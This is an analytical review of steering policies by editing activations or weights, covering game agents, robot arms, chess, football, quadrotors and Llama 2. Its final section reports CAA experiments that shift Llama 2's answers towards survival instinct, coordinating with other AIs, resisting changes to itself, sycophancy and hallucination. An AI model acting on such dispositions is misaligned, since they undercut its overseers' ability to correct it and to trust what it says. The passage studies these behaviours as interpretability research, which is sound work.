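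### A failed attempt to change goals

A similar approach failed in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which an agent earns rewards for achievements such as gathering materials and making tools. One experimenter trained probes on a transformer agent with about five million parameters to predict which achievement it would complete next, which item it would gather or craft next, and which square it would interact with next. The probes were accurate, but using their weights as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

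A likely reason is that probes trained on the raw observation were just as accurate. An agent that has no wood and is standing next to a tree will probably gather some, which is predictable from the screen alone. The probes on the activations may therefore have picked up the situation that leads to a behaviour rather than anything that selects it. In Sokoban, the probes on the memory were clearly more accurate than those on the board, and the edits worked. Two agents are too few to establish a rule, but the comparison with the raw observation is easy and seems sensible to make before trying to steer.

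Changing the weights worked better in Craftax. The experimenter trained copies of the agent further, each on a different reward, such as one only for killing cows or only for making torches, and then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original to earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy. When the agent received the weights for two goals at once, it generally pursued both.

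The experimenter interpreted these weights as controlling reflexes tied to particular goals, and saw no sign of a general planner that could be directed at any target. The scores measure only the new reward, so they do not show how well the altered agent played the ordinary game. The comparison also changed two things at once, since the successful edits acted on weights instead of activations and came from training on a reward instead of from a probe. A steering vector trained on the same rewards, as in PGS, would show which change mattered.

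## Height and speed in robot arms

A robot arm that moves a bowl to a plate can carry it low or high, slowly or quickly, and succeed either way. The height and speed of the trip result from many small movements, whereas the routes in the grid and in Sokoban branch at one point. A constant push upwards could therefore be a sensible way to raise the arm. But the arm also has to come down to grasp and release the bowl, and there the push would get in the way, as it did on the top right square of the grid.

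The policies in these experiments are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which turn a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into arm movements. Developers make them by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further on recorded robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, the model in most of the experiments below, has seven billion parameters and uses Llama 2 as its language model. It divides each component of a movement into 256 bins and treats each bin as a token, so it picks movements much as a language model picks words. Most of the tests use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks.

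### Choosing neurons by their words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, proposed a way to steer VLAs without any robot data or rewards. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, which computes a list of activations f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. Each activation multiplies its own fixed list of numbers, called a value vector, and the block adds up the results:

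output = f₁(x) w₁ + f₂(x) w₂ + …

The network's last step converts vectors of this kind into token scores, so applying it directly to a value vector shows which tokens that vector's neuron promotes. Several neurons in OpenVLA give their highest scores to "up", "Up" and "UP". Robot training does not seem to erase such associations. Häon and colleagues sampled ten neurons per layer and found recognisable patterns about as often in the robot model π₀ as in the vision-language model it came from.

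To steer, they pick a set S of neurons with suitable words and overwrite their activations with a fixed number α. The output of the block then changes by

Σ (α − fᵢ(x)) wᵢ, summed over the neurons i in S

If these neurons are normally close to zero, overwriting them is almost the same as adding a fixed steering vector. If they are normally active, the change depends on the observation, and overwriting also removes any information they carried.

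A neuron that promotes the token "up" does not necessarily promote the action tokens that raise the arm. Some of the selected neurons are also ambiguous. The top tokens of one "low" neuron include both "low" and "high", and two of the six "fast" neurons mainly promote words for risk.

### Movement without success rates

In simulation, Häon and colleagues tested edits to "fast" and "slow" neurons in OpenVLA on ten long tasks. The robot's hand moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" edit than with the "slow" one. This comparison does not show how much either edit changed the behaviour of the unedited policy.

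They also tested a UR5 robot arm controlled by π₀-FAST, a three-billion-parameter VLA. They first fine-tuned it on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin into a basket, 25 each at a low, medium and high carrying height. All 75 had the same instruction, so the policy, much like the grid agent, learned several ways of doing the task without labels for them. Overwriting six "low" neurons with the value 10 lowered the highest point of the arm's path over ten trials. The "high" edit and overwriting six random neurons both gave results similar to those without an edit. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal path as high.

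The speed test had a similar result, with an effect for "slow" but not for "fast". In this test, however, the arm made only unedited movements, while the computer calculated at every step the movement that each edit would have produced. All the edits were tested on the same camera images, so their single movements can be compared fairly, but the test cannot show whether a slowed arm would finish the task.

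Tcheng and Zhu point out that Häon and colleagues do not report task success. Without it, a lower or slower movement could mean that steering redirected the arm or disrupted it, because an arm that fumbles may also stay low and move slowly. The comparison with random neurons makes general damage a less likely explanation, but the six random neurons may have had little influence on the arm.

### Height and success together

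Tcheng and Zhu measured both outcomes on LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks that share the same objects and layout. They overwrote 20 "up" neurons in a version of OpenVLA and also tried adding the word "high" to the instruction. For comparison, they trained small weight updates on two tasks, putting a bowl on a cabinet and on a plate, and kept the other eight for testing. Each task had 50 starting positions.

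The table uses the height score described earlier, where one point equals about 22 mm for the two trained tasks. ES and GRPO are two methods for training the updates.

| Edit | Height score, two trained tasks | Success, two trained tasks | Success, eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Word "high" in the instruction | +0.09 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Neurons, strength 10 | −0.31 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
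| Neurons, strength 20 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 256-number update, ES | +5.78 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| 256-number update, GRPO | +2.93 | 0.93 | 0.54 |

Steering the "up" neurons at strength 10 lowered the bowl by about 7 mm and caused a third of the attempts at the other eight tasks to fail. At strength 20, the policy hardly ever succeeded. The steering disrupted the policy, since success fell with no gain in height.

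The effect varied between tasks. When the arm had to put the bowl on the stove, steering at strength 10 raised it by about 3 mm and left success at 0.98. Three of the eight other tasks (opening a drawer, pushing a plate and turning on the stove) involve no carrying. An edit for carrying height cannot help with them, and a push upwards could easily make the hand miss the drawer handle or the plate.

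### Learned updates also cost competence

The trained updates change the weights of the feed-forward blocks. Each of the model's 32 layers has eight adjustable numbers, which set the mixture of fixed random matrices that the method adds to the weights. The evolution strategy, ES, tries random variations of all 256 numbers and moves towards those with the best scores. GRPO, a policy gradient method, compares attempts from the same starting position and makes the actions in the better ones more likely.

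With ES, the arm carried the bowl 120 mm higher on one trained task and 135 mm higher on the other. With GRPO, it carried the bowl 85 and 44 mm higher. The success rate stayed above 0.9 on both tasks, so both updates redirected the policy there. The policy could therefore carry the bowl high, although the neuron edit did not make it do so. On the stove task, which was not used to train the updates, GRPO also raised the bowl by 54.5 mm with a success rate of 0.98, and ES raised it by 74.3 mm with a success rate of 0.80.

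Across all eight other tasks, however, both updates reduced success more than the neuron edit did at strength 10, so activation edits are not the only changes that reduce competence. Even a smaller GRPO update, which had only eight adjustable numbers in the whole network and raised the bowl by about 4 mm, reduced success on the other tasks to 0.64, almost the same as the 0.63 for the neuron edit.

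The training objective probably explains much of this loss. Its minimum success rate of 0.9 applied only to the two trained tasks, so it did not penalise updates that harmed performance on the others. A reward that included all ten tasks might have preserved performance on more of them, but Tcheng and Zhu did not test this.

Shrinking the updates recovered much of the lost success. At 60% of its full size, the 256-number GRPO update still raised the bowl by 32 mm, half its full effect, and success on the other tasks returned to 0.93. Choosing how far to shrink an update requires results on other tasks.

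Shrinking also makes it possible to compare the two training methods at the same success rate on the other tasks. When that rate is 0.90, GRPO raises the bowl by about 36 mm and ES by about 10 mm. Both adjust the same number of parameters, so GRPO seems to have found a direction that changes height with less effect on everything else. Tcheng and Zhu attribute this to GRPO's use of gradients, which assign credit to individual actions, whereas ES uses only a score for the whole attempt. The size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one training run per setting.

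### Was the neuron edit given a fair chance?

The comparison favours the learned updates, partly because Tcheng and Zhu tested each one at many sizes but tried only two strengths for the neurons. Häon and colleagues had used strengths from 2 to 20. A weaker edit to the neurons would probably have done less damage, but height changed in the wrong direction at strength 10, so there is little reason to expect that a weaker edit would have increased it much.

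The 256-number GRPO update used 12,800 practice attempts and the ES update used 61,440, all scored for height, while the neuron edit used none. As in Craftax, the comparison therefore mixes the effect of training on a reward with the effect of editing weights instead of activations.

The policy also differed. Häon and colleagues warn that the meaning of a value vector can shift between models and tasks, so "up" neurons from one version of OpenVLA may behave differently in another. They had also trained their real arm's policy on demonstrations at three heights. Tcheng and Zhu used a version trained for success alone on all 130 LIBERO tasks. Its carrying height varied by only about 22 mm between the 5th and 95th percentiles, so it may not have learned a distinct "high" style that a few neurons could select.

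Finally, Tcheng and Zhu's version of OpenVLA, which sorts movements into bins, may be unusually easy to break. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced the original OpenVLA's activations with close but inexact copies made by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. Success fell to zero at every layer except the last. Grant and colleagues' explanation is that small errors push a movement into the wrong bin and later tokens build on the mistake. A version that produces continuous numbers instead of bins kept a success rate of 99.2% under the same kind of edit.

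They cite the same study for the finding that changing a single learned feature can sharply reduce success. That holds for some VLAs but not all. Grant and colleagues removed one feature at a time from five models. In most layers of the parts of π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.5 that generate actions, at least 40% of removals reduced success by 50 percentage points or more. In almost every layer of the other three models, fewer than 10% of removals did so.

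Strengthening or reversing features gave similar results. Multiplying features by −3 reduced success by 84 points in π₀.₅ but by 6 points in OpenVLA-OFT, the version with continuous actions. A strength that severely impairs one robot policy may therefore have little effect on another.

These objections weaken any general claim that overwriting neurons must disrupt a robot, but in this policy the edit still reduced success and didn't raise the arm by any useful amount.

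### Varying the strength during a task

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* replaces the fixed strength with one that changes during the task. Its method, CTRL-STEER, measures the arm's height or speed at each step and sets the strength from the result. The error e_t is the target value minus the current one, and the simpler of its two controllers sets

α_t = 4 e_t + 0.5 (sum of errors so far) + 1 (e_t − e_{t−1})

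and limits the result to between 0 and 20. The first term reacts to the present error, the second to errors that persist and the third to sudden changes. Engineers call this a PID controller.

The second controller is a small policy trained separately for each task by reinforcement learning. It receives one reward for height or speed and another for completing the task, and it can set a different strength for each of ten neurons.

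The next table compares both with fixed strengths on OpenVLA. Its figures are averages over the four LIBERO task sets, each with ten tasks.

| Method | Success, height | Average height (m) | Success, speed | Average speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 71.4% | 0.79 | 71.4% | 14.2 |
| Fixed strength 5 | 70.8% | 0.79 | 71.6% | 14.4 |
| Fixed strength 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 | 57.9% | 14.1 |
| Fixed strength 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 | under 2% | 12.3 |
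| PID controller | 71.0% | 0.79 | 72.5% | 14.3 |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 | 76.1% | 14.2 |

A fixed strength of 10 did no measurable harm in the height tests, unlike in Tcheng and Zhu's experiment. The two groups used different versions of OpenVLA and probably different neurons, so the same strength may not have changed both models equally. But strength 10 didn't raise the arm here either, and strength 20 again caused most attempts to fail.

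The learned controllers had the highest success rates, 73.88% for height and 76.12% for speed. With 20 attempts at each of 40 tasks, that is 591 and 609 successes out of 800, compared with 571 for the unedited policy. Chance could easily explain the gain of 20 successes, but less easily the gain of 38.

Neither controller noticeably raised the arm's average height or speed. The learned controller did not raise average height by more than 6 mm or average speed by more than about 0.1 cm/s in any task set. Averages over a whole attempt include the time spent grasping, which can hide a change in how the arm carries objects. But the 95th percentile of height, which should be less sensitive to this, did not rise overall either. Most of these results therefore look like Edit C in the earlier example, where the policy stays competent but its behaviour hardly changes. The higher success may come from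 training each controller to complete its own task, since Sinii and colleagues found that even constant offsets can improve performance when the reward is for success.

The tables do not list the strengths the controllers set. If these were mostly low, the controllers preserved success largely by steering very little. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to put a mug in a microwave. With a fixed edit, it lifts the mug too high and hits the top of the microwave, while the learned controller reduces the strength in time. In the detailed results for this task, however, the unedited policy, the best fixed strength and both controllers each succeeded in 50% of attempts.

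### Measures that reward failure

CTRL-STEER's evidence for steering relies partly on two other measures. One of them, "area above threshold", adds up the arm's height above a set level over the whole attempt, so a longer attempt can score higher even if the arm has merely stopped in mid-air. This may have happened when X-VLA, another robot model, was steered at a fixed strength of 20. The area rose from 162 to 627, although average height fell from 1.04 to 1.02 m and success from 59% to 25%.

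The speed measure includes only moments when the arm moves faster than 20 cm/s. At a fixed strength of 20, it rose from 3.0 to 4.2 on OpenVLA, while average speed fell and almost every attempt failed. An arm that jerks and then stalls can score well. Both measures can improve because the policy has become worse at its task, as can the upper route's share of successes under Edit A.

The most convincing result for CTRL-STEER comes from a different set of simulated tasks, based on the BridgeData V2 robot dataset. The learned controller increased average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s, and success rose from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed strength of 20 raised speed further, to 25.2 cm/s, but reduced success to 14.9%. Average speed doesn't have the weakness of the other two measures, so the increase looks like real redirection. The paper does not report how many attempts were made or how much they varied,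 so the reliability of these figures is hard to judge.

### Choosing a robot's goal

Edits can have much clearer effects on which task a robot performs. In scenes that allowed several tasks, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then computed a contrastive vector, the average difference between activations with the true instruction and with the filler. As with the cheese vector in the maze, the two inputs differ, so their activations don't cancel out.

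The researchers added this vector at one early layer of the part of π₀.₅ that processes images and language. The robot then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts. It succeeded in 12 attempts without the edit and 139 when given the true instruction. A random vector of equal length led to 6 successes, and a vector for another task led to 2. The edit therefore selected the task, and the robot could still complete it in most attempts.

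A similar edit had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which completed the chosen task in 8 of 30 attempts with the edit and 6 without it. The tests also do not show that a vector can override an instruction, because filler had replaced the original instruction.

Editing the part of π₀.₅ that generates movements had a different effect. Grant and colleagues recorded its activations during one task and copied them back in, step by step, while the robot was supposed to perform another. The arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated attempts. In tests on a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its place in the recording. In all 50 trials, the hand went to the object's old position and closed on nothing, or on the wrong block if one was there.

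## Objectives the policy was never trained on

An experimenter could test a robot arm's competence by editing its activations so that it drops a bowl less often, which serves the trained objective. Making the arm carry the bowl higher tests preference, provided it still succeeds, because the trained objective leaves carrying height open. Making it stay out of view of a camera that wasn't in the room during training introduces a new objective, which may require information that the policy never receives.

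Suppose a lamp lights either the top or the bottom row of the grid in each episode, and the agent should take the dark row. If the agent observes only its own position, a fixed vector can make it favour the top row but not the dark row, because the edit is the same whichever row is lit. Something outside the policy has to detect which row is lit and add or subtract the vector accordingly.

### Raising success at the trained task

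Miao and colleagues designed COAST, the method that brought the grid agent close to an even split, to make robots succeed more often. Miao and colleagues record activations from successful and failed attempts at a task and compute one matrix from each set. Along a direction in which the activations have variance λ, the matrix multiplies them by

λ / (λ + c)

where c is a constant that the experimenter sets. With c = 1, a direction with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its size, and a direction with a variance of 0.1 keeps 9%.

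COAST then combines the two matrices into one that preserves directions that vary a lot among successes but little among failures. If the success matrix keeps 90% of a direction and the failure matrix keeps 10%, the combined matrix keeps 82%. If both keep 90%, the combined matrix keeps 10%. While the robot runs, COAST blends the filtered activations with the original ones, usually giving the filtered version a weight of 0.1 or 0.3.

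On ten long LIBERO tasks, COAST raised the success rate of the robot model π₀.₅ from 43% to 80%. CAA raised it by four percentage points, and fine-tuning on the same 15 attempts per task lowered it by three. On another robot model, GR00T N1.5, COAST raised the success rate by 16 points, while a filter with the same strengths but random directions lowered it by two, so the choice of directions matters.

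The size of the gains is less certain. Fully trained models rarely fail on LIBERO, so Miao and colleagues used an early checkpoint, and further training might have produced the same improvement. GR00T was fully trained, so its smaller gain is more informative. The search for good settings may also have inflated some results. Miao and colleagues say they chose settings on training attempts, but they describe one table of results as the best of nine settings per task. If they picked the best setting using the 30 test attempts, chance alone could add about 13 percentage points to the measured success rate of a task whose true rate is 57%.

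COAST puts all successes into one set, however the robot achieved them, so it doesn't target any particular way of succeeding. Its gains could still come partly from changing which way the robot chooses. If a robot can reach around an obstacle or over it, and reaching over fails more often, an edit could raise the success rate just by making the robot reach around. Recording the robot's route in each attempt would show whether this happens.

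*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) steers AwareVLN, a policy that guides a mobile robot through a building from written directions, after a camera change had disrupted its behaviour. At each step, AwareVLN either outputs a movement directly or first writes out its reasoning. Switching to an unfamiliar fisheye camera cut the share of steps with reasoning from 12% to 3%.

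A contrastive vector was built from AwareVLN's average activations for reasoning and for direct action, then added at the first output token. At strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the policy reasoned on 20%, 55%, 90% and 100% of the test inputs. With a random vector, it never reasoned on more than 3%. The contrastive vector clearly controls whether AwareVLN reasons, but this test did not measure whether the robot reached its destination.

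In real buildings, success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, which matches 16 and 32 successes in 43 trials. Both figures come from the same trials. Each trial began with the unsteered policy. If an operator judged that it had failed, either by taking a wrong turn without correcting it or by getting stuck in a loop, the researchers switched on the steering and let the robot continue. The second figure counts the 16 trials that succeeded without steering plus the 16 of the 27 failed trials in which the robot then recovered.

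The steered figure could not have been lower than the unsteered one, whatever the vector did. Some robots might also have recovered with more time or after a random disturbance, and Makowski and colleagues do not report a comparison in which the robot continued without steering. The result is a gain in competence that relied on a person to notice each failure, and it is not evidence about choice among successful routes.

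Another experiment applied the neuron method of Häon and colleagues to a different navigation policy. Strengthening "forward" neurons and suppressing "turn" neurons increased forward movements by 3.2% and reduced left turns by 19.3% over five episodes. This is closer to a test of preference, but without success rates we can't rule out that the robot missed turns it needed to make.

### Chess puzzles

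Poupart and colleagues also applied PGS to Maia-1500, a chess network trained to predict the moves of human players with a rating of 1500. The temporary reward was 1 for a puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. For each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), they fitted one vector on 40 puzzles with an action KL budget of 0.1. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. In a skewer, the more valuable piece is in front and has to move out of the way.

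On new puzzles, a tactic's own vector raised the average log-probability of the solution by 0.403, which multiplies a typical probability by about 1.5, for example from 0.20 to 0.30. All three vectors together raised it by 0.804, or from 0.20 to about 0.45. Fine-tuning gained 0.382 with one adaptation and 0.807 with all three, but it stored 663,552 numbers, while PGS stored 1,152. Results were similar for networks trained on players rated 1100 and 1900, although the best method varied.

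The combined KL of 0.69 suggests that the three vectors do much the same thing. Their KLs would add up to roughly 0.3 if they changed the policy in unrelated ways, whereas adding three identical vectors would triple the strength and multiply a single vector's KL by nine, to 0.9. This calculation is rough for edits of this size, but the gains also suggest overlap, since every tactic gained at least about 1.5 times as much when the other two vectors were also active. The vectors may therefore promote tactical moves in general rather than forks, pins or skewers in particular. Testing the fork vector alone on pins and skewers would help to settle this.

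A puzzle's solution is normally much better than the other legal moves, so the test measures skill at finding the right move rather than choice among equally good moves. Poupart and colleagues describe it as measuring "tactical preference rather than playing strength". They are right that it doesn't show whether the steered network would win more games, but preferring the correct move to worse ones is still a form of competence.

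Maia was trained to predict what people play, including their mistakes, which is not quite the same skill as finding tactics. A 1500-rated player misses many tactics, so a vector that makes the network find them may also make it worse at predicting such players. Testing the steered network on ordinary human games would measure any such loss.

The chess results also show that PGS can do more than push a policy towards particular actions. In the gridworld, an edit just before the action scores worked almost as well as one deeper in the network. In chess, editing only the part that produces the move scores gained just 0.093 with one vector and made solutions less likely with three. Editing only the first of the six main blocks gained 0.417. Forks can involve any piece on any square, so a constant bonus for certain moves helps little across puzzles. An early edit can change how later layers evaluate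 each position.

To test whether steering can redirect a chess network's preference, an experimenter could collect positions in which a strong chess program rates two moves as equally good, such as a quiet move and an exchange of pieces. A steering vector would redirect the preference if it made the network choose exchanges more often without lowering the average rating of its moves.

### Passing in simulated football

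The football experiment is closer to such a test. A team can win with many passes or few, so the aim of winning doesn't determine how much it passes. Poupart and colleagues used four trained teams in a football simulator and focused on one that relies on pressing its opponents and rarely passes. They rewarded completed passes and compared all methods at about the same KL divergence.

The table gives averages and standard deviations for full matches against the same policy, presumably without the edit. Goal difference is goals scored minus goals conceded.

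| Method | Passes attempted | Passes completed | Goal difference | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 12.8 ± 7.7 | 6.0 ± 4.6 | 0.20 ± 0.45 | – |
| Random vector | 17.8 ± 11.5 | 5.6 ± 6.6 | −0.20 ± 0.84 | 0.11 |
| ReFT | 26.0 ± 13.1 | 16.0 ± 13.5 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | 56.4 ± 23.8 | 32.0 ± 17.7 | −0.40 ± 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.0 ± 11.9 | 4.8 ± 6.5 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.10 |
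| PGS | 64.0 ± 31.0 | 29.8 ± 16.0 | −0.40 ± 1.14 | 0.12 |

PGS increased completed passes from 6.0 to 29.8 a match, while the random vector had no such effect. The team completed about 47% of its attempted passes both before and after the edit, so the increase came from attempting more passes. This suggests a change in style rather than in passing skill.

Fine-tuning did not increase passing, although it worked well in the gridworld and in chess. At a KL of 0.1, much of the change to the policy may have affected decisions other than passing. The table shows only that fine-tuning failed at this size of edit, and a larger update might have worked.

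Goal difference fell by 0.60 with PGS, but the averages appear to cover only five matches each. Results vary so much between matches that the true effect could be anything from a loss of about two goals a match to a gain of nearly one. It would take many more matches to tell whether the team plays as well as before.

Poupart and colleagues fitted a separate steering vector on the team's matches against each of the other three teams, then tested every vector against all four. Each vector increased the average number of completed passes against every opponent, and the vector fitted on matches with more passing had the largest effect in every case.

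Transfer to other teams and behaviours was much less reliable. Poupart and colleagues tried to increase passes, regained possession and shots for all four teams, fitting each vector on the team's own matches. Only five of the twelve averages rose, about as many as expected by chance. One team that normally completed 70.2 passes a match completed 28.2 after an edit meant to increase passing. Fitting the vectors instead on matches by the team strongest in each behaviour did no better, with increases in four of nine cases.

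It is difficult to decide which actions deserve credit for a pass. In a test with data from one match, the pressing team completed 7.4 passes without an edit, 7.2 with a discount factor of 1, and 29.8 with a discount factor of 0.25. Without discounting, every action in a match receives credit for all the passes that follow, so the few decisions that led directly to a pass hardly stand out. This problem is much smaller in the grid, where trips are short.

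Poupart and colleagues also steered the pressing team towards a better goal difference. This tests competence, because a better goal difference helps the team win. Goal difference improved from −1.00 to 0.20 against the opponent used for fitting, but fell from 0.20 to −0.40 against the team's own policy. With so few matches, chance could have produced either change.

### Steering quadrotors with a second policy

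*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with a second policy, because the wanted behaviour depends on what is happening around each robot. The original policy flies eight simulated quadrotors (small four-rotor aircraft) through a room full of obstacles. Each robot observes its own state and goal, its two nearest neighbours and the distances to nearby obstacles. The policy learned only to reach the goals without collisions.

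Das and colleagues edit a layer with 30 activations. A sparse autoencoder first turns these into learned features, and the researchers select the features that correlate best with measurements of the wanted behaviour. At every step, a small controller chooses a multiplier m and an offset c for each selected feature f:

f′ = m f + c

The autoencoder then turns the features back into activations, and the frozen policy computes the rotor thrusts. Each feature corresponds to a fixed direction in the layer, so the edit amounts to adding several steering vectors whose strengths change over time.

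The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate controller for each of three behaviours. The first was following a speed profile, which required each robot to match a velocity that changed during the flight. The second was keeping formation, which required groups of four to fly in a square. The policy's original training objective neither required nor ruled out these two behaviours. The third, avoiding surveillance cameras, is a new objective, because the original training had no cameras and the policy has no input for them.

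The next table gives results over 1,000 simulated room layouts. The fixed vector follows the single feature most closely associated with the behaviour. "Offsets only" is the controller without multipliers. A robot counts as reaching its goal if it ends within 0.8 m of the goal without colliding at any point.

| Method | Deviation or exposure | Episodes without collision | Robots reaching goal |
|---|---|---|---|
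| **Speed profile (error in m/s)** | | | |
| No edit | 0.322 | 99.0% | 88.8% |
| Fixed vector | 0.305 | 99.0% | 88.2% |
| Controller, offsets only | 0.129 | 80.6% | 85.7% |
| Full controller | 0.085 | 98.7% | 89.9% |
| **Formation (relative error)** | | | |
| No edit | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Fixed vector | 0.466 | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| Controller, offsets only | 0.096 | 76.4% | 81.4% |
| Full controller | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% |
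| **Cameras (exposure count)** | | | |
| No edit | 3,596.6 | 99.1% | 92.4% |
| Controller, offsets only | 1,261.0 | 45.8% | 35.0% |
| Full controller | 1,151.3 | 96.5% | 91.2% |

The full controller greatly improved speed tracking and formation with almost no loss of competence. The fixed vector barely affected speed, and in the formation test it disrupted the policy so badly that no robot reached its goal. But a fixed vector had little chance of succeeding at either task, because the target velocity keeps changing and a robot's place in the square depends on its teammates. A fairer test would use a constant objective, such as flying faster throughout or passing obstacles on the left.

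Das and colleagues did not test a fixed vector on camera avoidance because, they explain, the original policy's activations do not directly represent this objective. As with the lamp in the grid, a fixed vector could not respond to cameras whose positions change between layouts, though it might reduce exposure by making the robots fly faster.

With the full controller, camera exposure fell by 68%, and the share of robots reaching their goals fell by only 1.2 percentage points. However, episodes with a collision rose from 9 to about 35 per 1,000.

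Exposure counts each moment a camera can see a robot, so robots can lower it by failing to finish the trip. In one layout with dense camera coverage, the steered robots had no exposure, but some stopped short of their goals. With the full controller, such failures are too rare to explain most of the improvement. They may explain more of the result with offsets only, where just 35% of robots reached their goals.

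### What the controller contributes

The controller receives information that the original policy lacks. For camera avoidance, it receives the distance to the nearest surveillance zone from each of nine points around the robot. For formation, it receives the relative positions and velocities of all three teammates, while the original policy observes only the two nearest robots. For speed, it receives the difference between the current and desired velocities. Because the original policy has no information about the cameras, any response to them must start with the controller.

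The activation controller still relies on the original policy to fly. A new policy trained from scratch on the formation reward did not learn to fly stably in the same number of training steps. Das and colleagues also trained a controller that corrected the rotor thrusts directly, using the same inputs and reward as the activation controller. In the speed test, this controller reduced the error only to 0.269, and 0.1% of the robots reached their goals. The extra inputs are therefore not enough on their own, at least with corrections of the size the researchers allowed.

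The autoencoder alone did not produce the improvement. When the controller left the features unchanged, formation error stayed at 0.284 and 99% of robots reached their goals. Restricting the edit to selected features helped. When a controller instead edited all 30 activations directly, formation error rose to 0.797 and only 12.7% of robots reached their goals. Editing every activation gives the controller many more ways to disrupt the flight, which probably makes training harder.

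Fine-tuning the original policy for formation reduced the error to 0.199 but also reduced the share of robots reaching their goals to 89.0%. Das and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting. The comparison may favour the controller, though, because they do not say whether the fine-tuned policy received the same extra information about teammates.

Two further tests would help separate the controller's contribution from the original policy's. A controller trained without the camera inputs would show how much exposure falls just because the robots fly faster or take different paths. An experimenter could also leave the activations alone and mark the surveillance zones as obstacles in the original policy's input, which already includes a similar grid of obstacle distances. If the robots then avoided the cameras equally well, the policy would already have had the necessary skill and lacked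 only the information about where to use it.

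## Choosing between acceptable answers in language models

A language model chooses one token at a time, so a complete answer is a trajectory. If someone asks for a short restaurant review, a model might begin with "The food was excellent" or "The food was terrible". These openings differ only in the fourth word, and both can lead to readable reviews, much as both routes in the grid lead to the goal. Answers that differ in tone or length can branch in many places, so no single token decides between them. An incoherent, off-topic or false answer is the equivalent of a failed trip.

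### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues measure the choice and the quality separately. For each request q, they take one answer with the wanted property, A₊, and one with the opposite property, A₋. They then compute two numbers from the probabilities that the model gives to these texts:

preference = ln[ P(A₊ | q) / P(A₋ | q) ]
utility = ln[ (P(A₊ | q) + P(A₋ | q)) / (1 − P(A₊ | q) − P(A₋ | q)) ]

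If A₊ is the upper route and A₋ the lower one, preference is the rescaled share of successes that use the upper route, and utility is the rescaled success rate. In the earlier table, the unedited policy has a preference of −0.28. Edit A has a preference of 0.85 and a utility of 0.41, while Edit B has a preference of 1.63 and a utility of 3.89.

In two language models, preference at first rose roughly in proportion to steering strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Steering vectors, LoRA and fine-tuning all showed this pattern.

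The utility measure is weak for long answers because it covers only two specific texts. A 50-token review has a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ if each token has a probability of 0.5. If an edit makes the model write a third, equally good review, utility falls even though quality does not. Some of the measured decline may therefore reflect harmless rewording.

### Paired answers in Llama 2

In the original 2023 CAA experiments, Panickssery and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same multiple-choice question. They read the activations at the answer letter, one token after the point where a model would choose. The model had not chosen either letter, because the experimenters wrote both answers. During steering, they added the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

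The next table gives Llama 2 13B Chat's average probability for the answer that matches each behaviour, over 50 new questions per behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Choosing short-term reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
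| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Six of the seven vectors worked in both directions, though subtracting the coordination vector had little effect. Not all of the test questions offer a choice between acceptable answers. The hallucination questions offer a true answer and an invented one, so a shift towards hallucination is a loss of competence. The questions about short-term reward are more like the choice between the two routes. One asks whether the model would rather have a small cake now or a larger one later. Neither answer is wrong, and the unedited model was almost evenly split.

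In the smaller 7B model, steering affected multiple-choice and free-text answers differently. Adding the short-term vector left the multiple-choice probability almost unchanged, at 0.73 compared with 0.75, but it raised GPT-4's rating of how short-sighted the free-text answers were from 1.65 to 4.38 out of 10.

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether steering made the model worse at answering general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, which they rewrote with two options each. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. They conclude that steering has no significant effect. But guessing would score 0.5, so the worst case, subtracting the hallucination vector, removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. This test also used different questions from the steering tests, so it doesn't show whether the steered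 answers were good.

### Why a contrast after the choice can work

If a model answers the same question twice and samples A once and B once, its activations just before the answer letter are identical, so the difference between them would be zero, as on the start square. CAA gets a non-zero vector by using the activations one token later, when the letter is part of the input.

That vector is post-decision, like the one in the grid, but the design of the pairs removes much of what is irrelevant to the behaviour. Suppose the activation at the letter is a sum of a part q from the question, a part a or b from the letter, and a part that is +c if the answer shows the behaviour and −c if it shows the opposite. When A is the answer that shows the behaviour, the difference is

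(q + a + c) − (q + b − c) = a − b + 2c

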